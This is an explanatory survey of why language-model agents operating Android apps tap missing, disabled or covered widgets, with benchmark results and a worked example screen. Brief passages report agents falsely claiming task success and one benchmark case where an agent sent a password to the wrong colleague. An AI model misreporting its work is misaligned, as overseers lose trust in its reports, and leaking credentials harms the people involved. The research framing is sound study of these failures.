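# Hallucinated and non-functional actions in language-model agents that operate mobile apps, and how interface filtering and runtime feedback reduce them

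## What are hallucinated and non-functional actions on a phone screen?

A mobile agent is a program in which a language model reads a phone's screen and issues taps, swipes and text to carry out a user's task, such as playing music or changing a setting. It works through the app's menus much as a person would. The survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chatbot can recommend coffee beans, while a phone agent can open the app and order a latte.

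A language-model agent operating a mobile app can make two kinds of error that a chatbot cannot. A hallucinated action rests on something absent from, or contradicted by, the agent's own input, such as a tap on a button that is not on the screen. A non-functional action targets a real widget (one element of an app's interface, such as a button, label, list row or text field) but has no effect in the widget's current state, perhaps because the app has disabled it. Agents often repeat these mistakes. Developers have tried removing unusable widgets before the model chooses an action, comparing the screen before and after each action, and recording actions that failed. How well these methods can work depends on how the phone describes its screen to other programs and how it routes a touch.

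### The agent's cycle

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered nine mobile agents, including five published research systems and four assistants that they left anonymous, and found a common workflow. After interpreting the user's request, the agent reads the screen and chooses an action, typically by giving the model the task, a description of the screen and some history. The agent's software executes the action on the phone, reads the screen again, and then usually has the model check whether the action had the intended effect. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete.

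Some assistants from phone makers use the model only to parse the request, then run fixed scripts to carry it out. These scripts are predictable but inflexible. An agent that uses the model to choose each target can adapt to an unfamiliar app, but it can also choose a target that does not exist.

*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Android agent that ran on models such as GPT-4, and sets out the cycle as a short algorithm. While the task is unfinished, the program builds a prompt from the task, the current screen and the history, gets an action from the model, executes it and adds it to the history. The algorithm records only the action, not whether it worked, so the model has to infer that from the next screen.

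An agent can execute an action in two broad ways. It can send a touch to a point on the display, either through a debugging connection from a computer or through low-level system functions. Or it can use Android's accessibility services, which screen readers also use, to request a click on a particular widget.

### The screenshot and the UI tree

An agent can read the screen from a screenshot or from the UI tree, the structured list of widgets that the operating system reports. Some agents send the screenshot directly to a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. Others first extract the words with text recognition, find the icons with an icon detector, and match the two by their coordinates. Several of the agents that Wu and colleagues examined use both the screenshot and the UI tree.

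A screenshot shows how a widget looks, and the model must infer from that whether it responds. The accessibility tree carries explicit attributes, but it exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids, and its accuracy depends on what the app's developers supplied. Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, the official reference for the tree's entries, warns that they may not correspond one-to-one with the app's interface components. Android Developers' *Make custom views more accessible (Views)* gives the example of a calendar built as a single component. A user can tap any day in it, but the tree contains no days unless the developer adds them separately. Liu and colleagues likewise report that tools that parse Android's interface often fail on non-standard controls.

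Five attributes bear on what a tap will do.

Clickable is the most direct of them. Android Developers' *View*, the reference for the basic building block of Android interfaces, defines it as whether a widget "reacts to click events". Enabled is a separate attribute, so a greyed-out Save button can be both disabled and clickable. TomTom's *OnDisabledClickListenerOwner*, which documents a workaround, notes that Android does not run a disabled widget's click code by default. Android also has its own setting that allows clicks on disabled widgets, so a disabled widget may still respond.

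Android's "visible to the user" label generally indicates whether a widget can be seen on the screen, but magnification can make it inaccurate. Between versions 16 and 29 of Android's programming interface, magnification could cause the system to report a visible widget as hidden. In other versions, a widget still counts as visible when magnification has pushed it off the display.

A widget's bounds are its rectangle in screen coordinates. They usually mark where a touch reaches the widget, but Android Developers' *Manage touch events in a ViewGroup* shows how a parent widget can enlarge or shrink a child's touchable area. The sample code extends the touchable area of a small image button by 100 pixels to the right and bottom, so a touch there triggers the button even though it is outside the bounds.

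The last attribute, drawing order, is a number that shows when Android draws a widget relative to its siblings, the widgets with the same parent. Android normally draws children over their parents and later siblings over earlier ones, though a developer can override both. Because the number only ranks siblings, a program comparing widgets from different branches of the tree must trace both back to a common ancestor and compare the branches there to find which widget is on top. Siblings may also have the same number, in which case it does not show which one is on top.

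Agents rarely pass all this to the model in raw form. Wen and colleagues report that the text of an average Android screen takes about 40,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), which was long for the models of 2024 and hard for them to interpret. AutoDroid therefore removes widgets that are invisible or have no text or image, and writes the rest as a short list in the style of a web page. Any such shortening determines which attributes the model can use.

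### An example screen

The table lists the eight widgets on an invented music app screen. The screen is 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high, with coordinates measured from the top left corner. Widgets E and F are siblings, and Android draws F after E. The last column gives the result of an ordinary touch at the centre of each widget's bounds.

| Widget | Bounds | Clickable | Enabled | Visible to user | Result of a tap |
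|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Play button | (420, 300) to (660, 540) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Music starts |
| B: "Liked songs" label, inside C | (160, 750) to (500, 830) | No | Yes | Yes | C responds and the list of liked songs opens |
| C: row containing B | (0, 700) to (1080, 880) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The list of liked songs opens |
| D: Download button | (120, 1000) to (960, 1140) | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing happens |
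| E: "More apps" button, underneath F | (60, 1900) to (1020, 2040) | Yes | Yes | Yes | F responds and an advertisement opens |
| F: banner | (0, 1860) to (1080, 2080) | Yes | Yes | Yes | An advertisement opens |
| G: Settings row, below the visible area | (0, 2500) to (1080, 2640) | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing happens, since the point is off the screen |
| H: heart icon | (900, 360) to (1020, 480) | No | Yes | Yes | The album joins the user's favourites |

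Judging by the clickable attribute alone would give the right answer for A, C and F and the wrong answer for the other five. A real screen would seldom have so many misleading elements, but each has a documented counterpart.

The most common case is a label inside a clickable row. Android Developers' *Understand gestures* describes a list of articles in which tapping a row's bookmark button sets the bookmark and tapping anywhere else in the row opens the article. Likewise, a tap on the label B goes to the row C, because B has no touch handling of its own. But the words "Liked songs" belong to B, which is marked non-clickable. In Jetpack Compose, Android's newer interface toolkit, a clickable element by default merges its children's labels into one logical item, as Android Developers' *API defaults* explains. AutoDroid does a similar merge. In a file manager, it joins the labels "Alarms" and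 "0 items" into a single button because both are inside the same clickable parent.

Android's own developers have deliberately made elements that, like D, are both clickable and disabled. In an earlier version of Android's month calendar, disabling a day also removed its click action. The screen reader TalkBack then focused first on the whole month and read out all the disabled dates. Android Open Source Project's *[SimpleMonthView] days should be set clickable even when disabled* keeps those days clickable so that TalkBack can focus on each one and announce it as disabled. This helps blind users but can mislead an agent that checks only whether an element is clickable. A disabled button also handles touches differently from a plain label. According to a comment in Android's source code, reproduced in Scrapbox's *android:clickableを追う*, a disabled clickable widget still consumes the touch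 without responding to it. If D sat inside a clickable row, a tap on D would not reach the row, whereas a tap on B does.

Where two buttons overlap, normally only the top one receives the touch, so a tap meant for E goes to the banner. The agent must scroll before it can tap G. Wen and colleagues observed that their agent seldom scrolled on its own, so AutoDroid scrolls through the whole page and adds what it finds to the list before it consults the model.

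The heart icon has the opposite problem from the Download button. It works, but the tree marks it as not clickable. This can happen when a developer writes code that listens for raw touches instead of using Android's standard click handling. The icon then responds to a tap, but the developer has to supply the accessibility information separately. Developers forget this often enough that Google's Android programming tools check for it and warn that such widgets may not handle accessibility actions properly.

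These results all assume that the agent touches a point on the screen. An agent that requests a click through the accessibility services could get the opposite result for two of the widgets. The request goes to E itself, regardless of what covers it, so "More apps" may well open. If the developer never defined a click action for the heart, requesting a click on it does nothing.

### How the model names its target

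After a model chooses an action, such as tapping "Play", the agent must still match it to a particular widget or screen position. This step, called grounding, depends on the form of the model's answer. That form also determines which mistakes a program can catch.

AutoDroid numbers each widget in its list. The model fills in a template with the widget's number, the type of action and any text to type, or gives the number −1 if the task is done. Wen and colleagues chose this format to restrict the model, which can write anything, to the options that exist. If the eight widgets above were numbered 0 to 7 and the model answered 12, the program could reject the answer before acting on the phone. This check would miss a valid number for the wrong widget. An invalid identifier can be very close to the right one. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test set for hallucinations in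 agents, describes an agent that tries to click element 339 when the identifier is a339, possibly because most of the other identifiers are plain numbers.

Other agents use screen coordinates, which a multimodal model can produce directly from a screenshot. The coordinates (540, 420) select A. But every point on the 1080 by 2400 screen is valid, so checking the coordinates can't reveal that the model has hallucinated a button. If it tries to tap a Shuffle button the app doesn't have, it will touch whatever is at that position, which could be blank space or the Download button.

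The model can also describe its target in free text ("tap Settings") and leave a separate program to find it. Android provides a text search of the tree that ignores case and accepts partial matches. On the example screen, a search for "Shuffle" returns an empty list, which exposes the error. A search for "songs" returns the label B but not the row C. If the program then discards non-clickable widgets, it has nothing left to tap, although a tap on the label would have worked. Partial matching can also return too many results. In an app with both "Download" and "Downloaded albums", a search for "Download" finds both.

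### Hallucinated, non-functional and merely wrong

A wrong action is any action that does not advance the task. Many wrong actions do not involve a widget that the agent invented or one that does not respond. For example, if the user wants to change a setting and the agent taps Play, the tap is wrong even though the button exists and works.

Zhang and colleagues draw the line by cause. On their account, hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions, namely those that result from fabricated or misperceived information in the model's input. An agent can also go wrong because it does not know the software, because its plan is bad, or because part of the history no longer fits in its input. They then sort hallucinated actions by what the action is unfaithful to:

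- The task instructions. A user asks to hear the liked songs, and the agent sets about downloading them for a trip that nobody mentioned.
- The interaction history. The agent repeats a step that it has already completed, or ignores the outcome of an earlier one.
- The observed environment. The agent taps a Shuffle button that is not there, or proceeds as if a page had opened when the screen still shows the old one.

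One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows how an ordinary error can lead to a hallucination. An agent in a simulated office had to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to switch to Mark's conversation with a badly formed click command, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge of how web pages work. The screen still showed the conversation with Mike, but the agent proceeded as if the switch had succeeded and sent Mark's password to Mike. Sending that message was a hallucination because it contradicted what the screen showed. MIRAGE-Bench's six environments cover websites, desktop computers, software projects and customer service, but not phones, so its categories are more likely to apply to mobile agents than its error rates are.

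Non-functional actions fit this scheme only partly, because they are defined by what happens after the tap, not by the reason for it. If the model's input marks the Download button, D, as disabled and the model taps it anyway, expecting a download to start, the action is both hallucinated and non-functional. But AutoDroid lists only a button's number, label, text and a hint about where it leads, not whether the button is enabled. A model that picks D from such a list hasn't invented or misread anything, because the list didn't show that D was disabled.

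Sometimes the phone's data is false. *Remove clickable from tiles that cannot be clicked* (Kozynski, 2024), a change to Android's own code, corrected tiles that were still marked as clickable although nobody could click them. The developers had removed the click action, but an open issue in the accessibility system left the mark in place. An agent that tapped one of those tiles would have acted consistently with its input, so making the model more careful about its input would not prevent the error, though better data might. Timing can cause a similar failure. If a button disappears after the screen is read but before the agent taps, the tap fails even though the agent chose a widget that was in its input.

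A tap aimed at the covered button E hits the banner instead and opens an advertisement, so the tap is non-functional for E even though the screen changes. A tap on D leaves the screen as it was, which is called a no-change failure.

Repeating an action can change how it is classified. The first tap on D, chosen from a list that omitted its disabled state, is non-functional but not hallucinated. If the next prompt records that the tap did nothing and the model taps D again in the same state, the agent is in a loop and is now also unfaithful to its interaction history. If the prompt records only "tapped Download", as AutoDroid's history would, the second tap is much less clearly unfaithful.

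## How often do agents make these errors, and how are they counted?

Mobile agents have no single error rate because researchers count different things. Some judge whether an action was sensible given what the model could see. Others record why a task failed, or whether the screen changed after each tap. The most direct figures come from an April 2026 test in which three small models hallucinated in 41% to 58% of cases. However, that test used situations where agents often make mistakes, and its definition of hallucination covers much more than taps on missing buttons.

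### Judging an action by what the agent knew

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, define a hallucinated action relative to the information the agent had when it chose. Let s be that information: the task, the screenshot and the history. Let a* be the best action open to an agent that knows only s. An action a is hallucinated if it meets two conditions:

- π(a | s) > π(a* | s). The model gives a a higher probability than it gives the best action.
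- Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ. The chosen action is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance, δ. Q is the result the agent can expect if it takes the action and then continues as well as its information allows.

Suppose the user of the music app in the earlier example wants to open the settings, which are below the visible part of the screen. Scrolling down gives a 90% chance of finishing the task, tapping the advertising banner gives 40%, and δ is 20 percentage points. If the model assigns 60% probability to tapping the banner and 30% to scrolling, tapping the banner is a hallucinated action. An alternative with an 80% chance of success would be within the tolerance.

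This definition excludes errors the agent could not have avoided. If nothing in its input shows that the Download button is disabled, tapping it may well be the best choice. But the formula doesn't require the model to have invented or misread anything. In the example, the model might have recognised the banner and planned badly. That would be an ordinary wrong action under MIRAGE-Bench's definition, but HalluClear's formula counts it as a hallucination. HalluClear's rates are therefore closer to a rate of avoidable wrong actions.

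Nobody can calculate the best policy for a real phone, so Jin and colleagues instead use human experts who see only what the agent saw. The researchers derived eight subtypes of error, four of perception and four of reasoning, from the failures of existing agents.

| Subtype | Example |
|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The agent types into a field that it has not yet selected, or acts while the page is still loading |
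| Element existence | It taps a back arrow that is not on the screen |
| Element attribute | It misjudges how a widget looks, what it does or how to operate it, for example by tapping a slider it should drag |
| Element relation | It means to tap a real button but touches the blank space nearby |
| Instruction | Told to click the first slide, it opens the settings |
| Context | It contradicts the history or its own reasoning, or uses an action that is not allowed |
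| Logic | It goes back in order to reach meeting information, though going back has nothing to do with it |
| Fact | It takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

An invented button counts as an element existence error. Non-functional actions have no category of their own. A tap on a visibly disabled button would probably count as an attribute error, typing into an unselected field is a state error, and a tap on blank space is usually a relation error.

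HalluClear also can't show whether an action works, because it tests single steps taken from recorded tasks. A judge assesses the action the model proposes, but no phone executes it. The history in each prompt comes from the recording and never includes the results of the model's own mistakes, so HalluClear can't measure loops, in which a model repeats a mistake.

### How reliable are the judges?

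Since experts could not read every answer, Jin and colleagues used three multimodal models as judges. They first tested the judges on cases they had labelled themselves. For each case, a judge gave one of the eight subtypes or a ninth label for no serious hallucination. The experts could accept up to three labels per case, and a judge's credibility is the share of those cases in which it gave an accepted label.

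Calculating the hallucination rate requires only a yes-or-no decision, which the judges made more accurately. The table shows both measures and the rate each judge found for three models of about seven billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, while GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are specialised for operating interfaces.

| Judge | Credibility | Yes-or-no accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
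|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.814 | 89.8% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.688 | 78.7% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 0.600 | 76.0% | 56.7% | 41.8% | 40.2% |

The three judges' hallucination rates are nearly the same for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but differ by up to 15 percentage points for GUI-Owl-7B. The strongest judge's rate for GUI-Owl-7B is almost as high as its rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general-purpose model, while the other two judges' rates are close to those for UI-TARS. The strongest judge deserves more weight, but the comparison remains uncertain because it depends so much on which judge is used.

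The credibility scores may also be somewhat too high. When several judges got the same case wrong, the experts reviewed it and could add the judges' answer to the accepted labels if they all found it reasonable. Jin and colleagues regard this as a way to correct human mistakes, and it may well be, but it also raises the judges' scores on the cases used to test them.

### Why these are not everyday rates

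Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 57.5% rate comes from a test pool of error-prone situations, so it doesn't mean that the model hallucinates in more than half of its actions on a phone. HalluClear also tested the model's accuracy on AndroidControl, a public set of recorded phone tasks. There, the model's action failed to match the recorded one in 39% of steps when it had an instruction for each step, and in 53% when it had only the overall goal. Both figures are below 57.5%, even though they include mistakes of every kind and some valid actions that differed from the recorded ones.

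Taps on nonexistent widgets make up only part of each rate in the table, so neither 57.5% nor any of the other rates measures how often agents make them. Jin and colleagues show the eight subtypes in a bar chart but give no number for element existence. The chart's vertical axis uses a square-root scale, which makes rare categories look more common than they are. Among Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception errors, the largest category was element relation, so the model confused positions or relationships more often than it invented a widget. UI-TARS made fewer perception errors but often ignored the instruction for the current step.

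### Timeouts are not a count of loops

Another approach is to let agents attempt whole tasks and record how failed runs end. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) tested 11 agents on 128 tasks in 26 Android apps. Most of the tasks require the agent to remember information, such as prices from one app that it must enter in another. On the first attempt, 1,265 runs failed, 72.3% of them by timing out. That share ranged from 22.6% for Agent-S2 to 93.9% for AppAgent.

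A timeout means only that the agent reached its step limit before finishing. *MemGUI-Agent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the limit as 2.5g + 1, where g is the number of steps in a reference solution. A task with a 10-step solution has a limit of 26. An agent can use up the spare steps by tapping a dead button, but also by exploring the wrong menus or taking a slow route that would eventually have worked.

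A later paper on a system called VeriGUI cites the 72.3% as timeouts caused by repeated ineffective actions, but MemGUI-Bench doesn't support that explanation. Its appendix on failures says that timeouts typically indicate inefficient exploration or an inability to find a sequence of actions that works, but it doesn't count how many runs contained a repeated or ineffective action.

The appendix's example of a timeout is a series of effective actions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to record a sound and save it as "MyTestAudio". It made the recording, then tried to delete the default name, "Record1", one character at a time, and ran out of steps. This is slow, but each successful deletion changes the screen and brings the task closer to completion, so the agent was not stuck in a loop.

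The share of failures that involve loops could be higher than 72.3%. An agent might tap a disabled button five times, give up and wrongly declare the task finished, and MemGUI-Bench would classify that failure under another cause.

The wide range between agents suggests that the software around the model matters. Agent-S2 and AppAgent both used Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test, so the difference in their timeout shares can't come from the model alone. But an agent with a low share of timeouts can still make many other errors. Agent-S2, for example, often completed the procedure with some of the required information missing.

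MemGUI-Bench also uses "hallucination" in its own way. It attributes an average of 58.9% of the 343 non-timeout failures to memory hallucination. In one case, UI-TARS saw an Apple share price of $226.91 and later used $143.92, which contradicts its history and fits the earlier definition of a hallucinated action. In another, an agent called M3A copied only four of nine app names into a note, but it didn't invent anything or tap a missing widget.

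### Sorting failures by cause

Reading the logs of failed runs gives a better idea of why they failed. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini on 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps. Each model attempted every task twice, once with text from the UI tree and once with the same text plus a screenshot, for a total of 300 runs of at most 10 steps each.

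The researchers checked every outcome by hand because the agent sometimes reported success when it had failed or had done only part of the task. Of the 300 runs, 209 failed, and one researcher then read all of these and sorted them by cause. The table combines failures that ended a run early with those that emerged later.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, text and screenshot | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, text and screenshot |
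|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not retrieve the app's interface | 27 | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| Could not identify the necessary widgets | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Confusing interface design | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right action chosen but not carried out | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Screen understood but wrong action chosen | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Completion or a mistake not recognised | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step limit reached | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
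| Impossible or ambiguous task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All failures, out of 75 runs | 55 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

About half of the failures (104 of 209) occurred because the agent could not retrieve the app's interface data. When asked to create a Reddit post, for instance, the agent lacked this data and had to explore without it. Screenshots did not reduce these failures, because they showed the agent what was on the screen but did not add any widgets to its data that it could act on. An agent that taps screen coordinates might get further, so this result depends partly on the software that Zhang and colleagues used, an extended version of the open-source agent AutoTask.

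Wrong choices by the model caused 27 failures, about 13%, and this category is also mixed. In one failure, the model confused the last-name and phone-number fields while creating a contact. Both fields existed and worked, so the action was wrong but functional. Zhang and colleagues do not count taps on missing or unresponsive widgets separately.

Only 11 of the 209 failures, about 5%, were due to the step limit, compared with 72.3% in MemGUI-Bench. The two studies differed in both tasks and method. In the smaller study, human examiners stopped a run when they saw that further progress was impossible, usually after four or five steps, and recorded the obstacle as the cause. If they had let those runs continue, many might have ended as timeouts. Because the share of timeouts depends partly on whether anyone intervenes, it can't serve as a general measure of how often agents get stuck.

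A better model can time out more often. The o4-mini model chose fewer wrong actions than GPT-4o and completed slightly more tasks, but 10 of its runs reached the step limit, against one of GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues observed that o4-mini corrected itself more, and some of those attempts ran out of steps. The step-limit category includes loops, inefficient behaviour, and correct but slow solutions, so these 11 failures are not all loops.

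### Counting the actions that change the screen

AndroidLab, another test environment for Android agents, comes much closer to measuring non-functional actions. Its Reasonable Operation Ratio is the share of an agent's operations that change the screen.

Suppose an agent performs ten operations in the music app. Six advance the task, three are taps on the disabled Download button, and one is a tap on the covered "More apps" button, which opens the advertisement on top of it. The six that advance the task and the tap that opens the advertisement change the screen, so the ratio is 7/10, or 70%. The three Download taps are no-change failures, and they correctly lower the ratio.

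But the tap that opened the advertisement counts as reasonable, although it had no effect on its intended target. An agent that opens and closes the same menu ten times would score 100% without making any progress, and UI-TARS could score 100% while slowly deleting a file name. Conversely, a useful operation can leave the screen unchanged, such as waiting for a page to load or copying text in an app that shows no confirmation. Depending on how the program compares the screens, a moving advertisement or a clock could also register as a change that the agent did not cause.

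The ratio also does not reflect the order of the actions. Three taps in a row on Download would lower it as much as one tap on each of three disabled buttons. Only the first case is a loop, and to detect it a researcher needs to know which action the agent took in which state, and whether that action had already failed there.

Judging each step by its contribution to the task avoids some of these problems. Liu and colleagues did this when building training data for MemGUI-Agent. They collected successful attempts by Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, and labelled 75.7% of the steps as reasonable. The rest included repeated errors, loops during recovery and counterproductive actions, but they did not publish separate counts.

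Roughly a quarter of the steps were unhelpful even in successful runs. The tasks were mostly simplified versions of those in MemGUI-Bench, and the count excluded failed runs, so the share for all runs could well be higher. Studies that examine only failed runs miss the errors made in successful runs.

### What task scores leave out

Most mobile benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. In Liu and colleagues' comparison from June 2026, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, completed 71.6% of tasks on AndroidWorld, 38.2% on MobileWorld and 11.7% on MemGUI-Bench. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the highest MobileWorld score of the open models they listed, at 43.9%. Their own agent, which used Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and managed its own record of the task, completed 37.5% of MemGUI-Bench's tasks on the first attempt and 62.5% within three attempts. These scores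 don't cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

Longer tasks may explain much of why GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scores lower on the harder benchmarks. Tasks average 8.4 steps on AndroidWorld, 27.8 on MobileWorld and 36.2 on MemGUI-Bench. If every step has the same probability p of going right and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Using the average lengths, the three scores correspond to a p of about 96%, 97% and 94%.

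These are not real error rates, because agents recover from some mistakes and steps differ in difficulty. But the calculation shows that a success rate can fall by almost half, as it does between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, without any increase in errors per step. So a low task score can't show how often an agent hallucinated a widget, tapped one that did nothing or repeated a failed action.

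## Why do agents choose widgets that do not exist or do nothing?

The way an agent's software prompts its model can encourage taps on missing buttons. If the prompt requests the location of the Shuffle button, most models trained to operate interfaces give a position even if the screen has no such button. Other likely causes are similar-looking widgets, expectations from other apps, crowded screens and misread histories. Controlled experiments support only some of these. For the rest, researchers have found the errors in a particular setting but have not shown that the setting causes them.

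### How the agent names its target

A model can give an invalid number, a point in empty space or an invented label, depending on the answer format. How often this happens varies by model.

*Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on Android apps, using text descriptions in which every widget had an identifier such as nd725. The models proposed impossible actions far more often than they broke the required format, which was rare. The two LLaMA2 models were especially prone to proposing impossible actions. The count of impossible actions includes any action that the prompt did not allow, so it doesn't separate out invented identifiers.

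When models that output coordinates miss their target, they usually hit another interface element, so a misplaced tap is more likely to trigger the wrong function than to do nothing. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten grounding models, which take a screenshot and a description such as "the Save button" and return a point. Depending on the model and the test set, 64% to 95% of the wrong clicks landed on another element. The median share across models was 74% to 89% in the five test sets, while random clicks would have hit an element only 23% to 39% of the time. However, most of the test sets show desktop software. Every item also had a real target, so the figures don't show where a model clicks when the target is absent.

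Some misses happen because the model gives the wrong coordinates for the right widget. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, found that ShowUI-2B, a small grounding model, hit the target in 75.9% of cases on a common test, and that more than a third of its misses were very close. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly described the "Notifications" entry as just below "Privacy and data", then gave coordinates that didn't match. The coordinate format causes this error, because a model that picks widgets from a list doesn't have to give a position.

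A text search can expose an invented label, but an agent loses that check if it passes the label to a grounding model instead. According to the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for turning video tutorials into training data, standard grounding models often return coordinates for a missing element because they rely on usual layouts, such as a close button near the top right corner.

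None of these studies tested one model on the same screens in all three formats, so they don't show which format leads to the fewest errors.

### Similar widgets and missing ones

In *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues distinguish two errors. In a confusion hallucination, the model picks a widget that resembles the target, such as the Table Tennis icon instead of Tennis. In a fabricated hallucination, it gives a position for something that isn't on the screen, such as 17 November in a calendar that doesn't show that date. Jin and colleagues call the second kind an element existence error.

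The GUI-HalluBench test began with about 5,000 phone, web and desktop screens. Detection software located the icons and text, a multimodal model proposed traps, and at least three people reviewed each trap. The final set has 2,000 cases, half in English and half in Chinese. About 40% test confusion, which a model passes by locating the right widget, and about 60% test fabrication, which it passes by declining to give a position.

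In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models decline. They altered 900 instructions so that nothing on the screen matched, for example by changing "upper left corner" to "upper right corner". The table shows both sets of results, with GUI-HalluBench's English and Chinese scores averaged. The first five are general-purpose models or commercial systems, and the rest specialise in interfaces.

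| Model | Right widget among similar ones (GUI-HalluBench) | Declined absent widget (GUI-HalluBench) | Declined absent widget (VenusBench-GD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 68.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 46.8% | 66.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | 50.1% | 70.8% | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.2% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.3% | 68.7% | 63.8% |
| SeeClick-9.6B | 36.6% | 24.0% | – |
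| CogAgent-9B | 45.7% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 46.1% | 36.1% | 5.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.6% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Aguvis-7B | 46.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| UGround-7B | 53.1% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| JEDI-7B | 62.3% | 41.3% | 11.0% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 63.5% | 59.7% | – |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.7% | 63.1% | – |

Even GUI-Owl-7B, the best at telling similar widgets apart, failed in a third of those cases. When the widget was absent, some models scored very differently on the two tests. UI-TARS-7B declined in 39.6% of GUI-HalluBench's cases and in none of VenusBench-GD's. Differences in screens, prompts and scoring may each explain part of the gap. VenusBench-GD's prompt included an instruction to answer [-1, -1] if a task was impossible, and only refusals in the exact form specified were counted. GUI-HalluBench's published prompt required coordinates and offered no way to decline. A refusal rate therefore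 depends on the prompt as well as the model.

In VenusBench-GD, 13 of the 18 interface models never correctly declined an impossible instruction, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 78.1% of cases. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-VL-8B declined far more often than the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (63.8% against 25.6%). Zhou and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the interface models adapted too closely to their training examples. That is plausible, especially if those examples always contain a valid target, and a later section examines the effects of such training. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only an association. A model can also decline often and still locate elements poorly. GPT-4o declined in 43% of the impossible cases but located only 4.5% of ordinary elements that the instruction identified by type or text.

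GUI-HalluBench attributes both kinds of hallucination to poor parsing, the ability to list a screen's elements and their positions. Models that parsed better hallucinated less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two average scores. The link was stronger for choosing between similar widgets (0.75 in English and 0.87 in Chinese) than for declining absent ones (0.51 and 0.68), so poor parsing may better explain why agents confuse similar widgets than why they choose absent ones. GPT-4o is a clear exception to the overall pattern. It declined 69.4% of the absent widgets in English, although only 4.3% of the elements it listed on English screens matched real ones.

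Two interventions tested the idea, but neither was conclusive. Telling four models to parse the screen before locating the target raised their average scores by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. The prompt also told them to output only the final coordinates, so we can't tell from their answers whether they parsed the screen. Further training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.0% to 73.0%, but the gain could have come from either the 20,000 parsing examples or the 10,000 examples of hallucination traps in the training data.

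Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In the ConClick tests, when at least two models got an item wrong, several chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. Something about the screen or the instruction must lead models to choose that element, although models with similar training may also share the same weaknesses.

### Expectations from other apps

A model that has seen many apps may expect a new one to work the same way. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports that UI-TARS-72B can keep choosing a three-dot menu for "settings" even when the instruction and the app clearly indicate a gear icon. The paper attributes this to the model's training history. That explanation fits the error, but nobody tested it by retraining the model on different layouts.

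The same paper has better evidence on why models answer impossible requests. It tested models on OSWorld-G, a desktop benchmark that includes 54 instructions no element on the screen can satisfy. Grounding models refused 0% to 18.5% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% when it had to locate the target directly. Gemini refused 68.5% when it first reasoned, as a separate task, about whether the request was possible, but it also wrongly refused 3.3% of valid requests.

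The model and the items were the same, so the change in procedure caused the improvement. Gemini could recognise that many of the elements were missing, but often gave a position anyway when asked to find them. The new procedure added both a separate decision and step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. With only 54 items, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

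Letting a model recheck its choice doesn't help every model. *LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) marked a model's chosen point on the screenshot, showed the model a close-up and let it confirm, correct or reject its choice. Without extra training, this improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-8B, which changed correct answers.

An instruction can also assume a function that the app lacks. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect requests outside an agent's competence, including those for unsupported functions. When each existing detector was set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the best still accepted 49% of unfamiliar inputs on phones, 46% on computers and 32% in web browsers.

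The GEM detector compares a new input with the agent's training data. It measures how far the model's internal representation of each training screenshot and instruction lies from the average. These distances form clusters, and GEM flags a new input if its distance falls outside the normal range of every cluster. On the four phone datasets, it classified at least 99% of inputs correctly.

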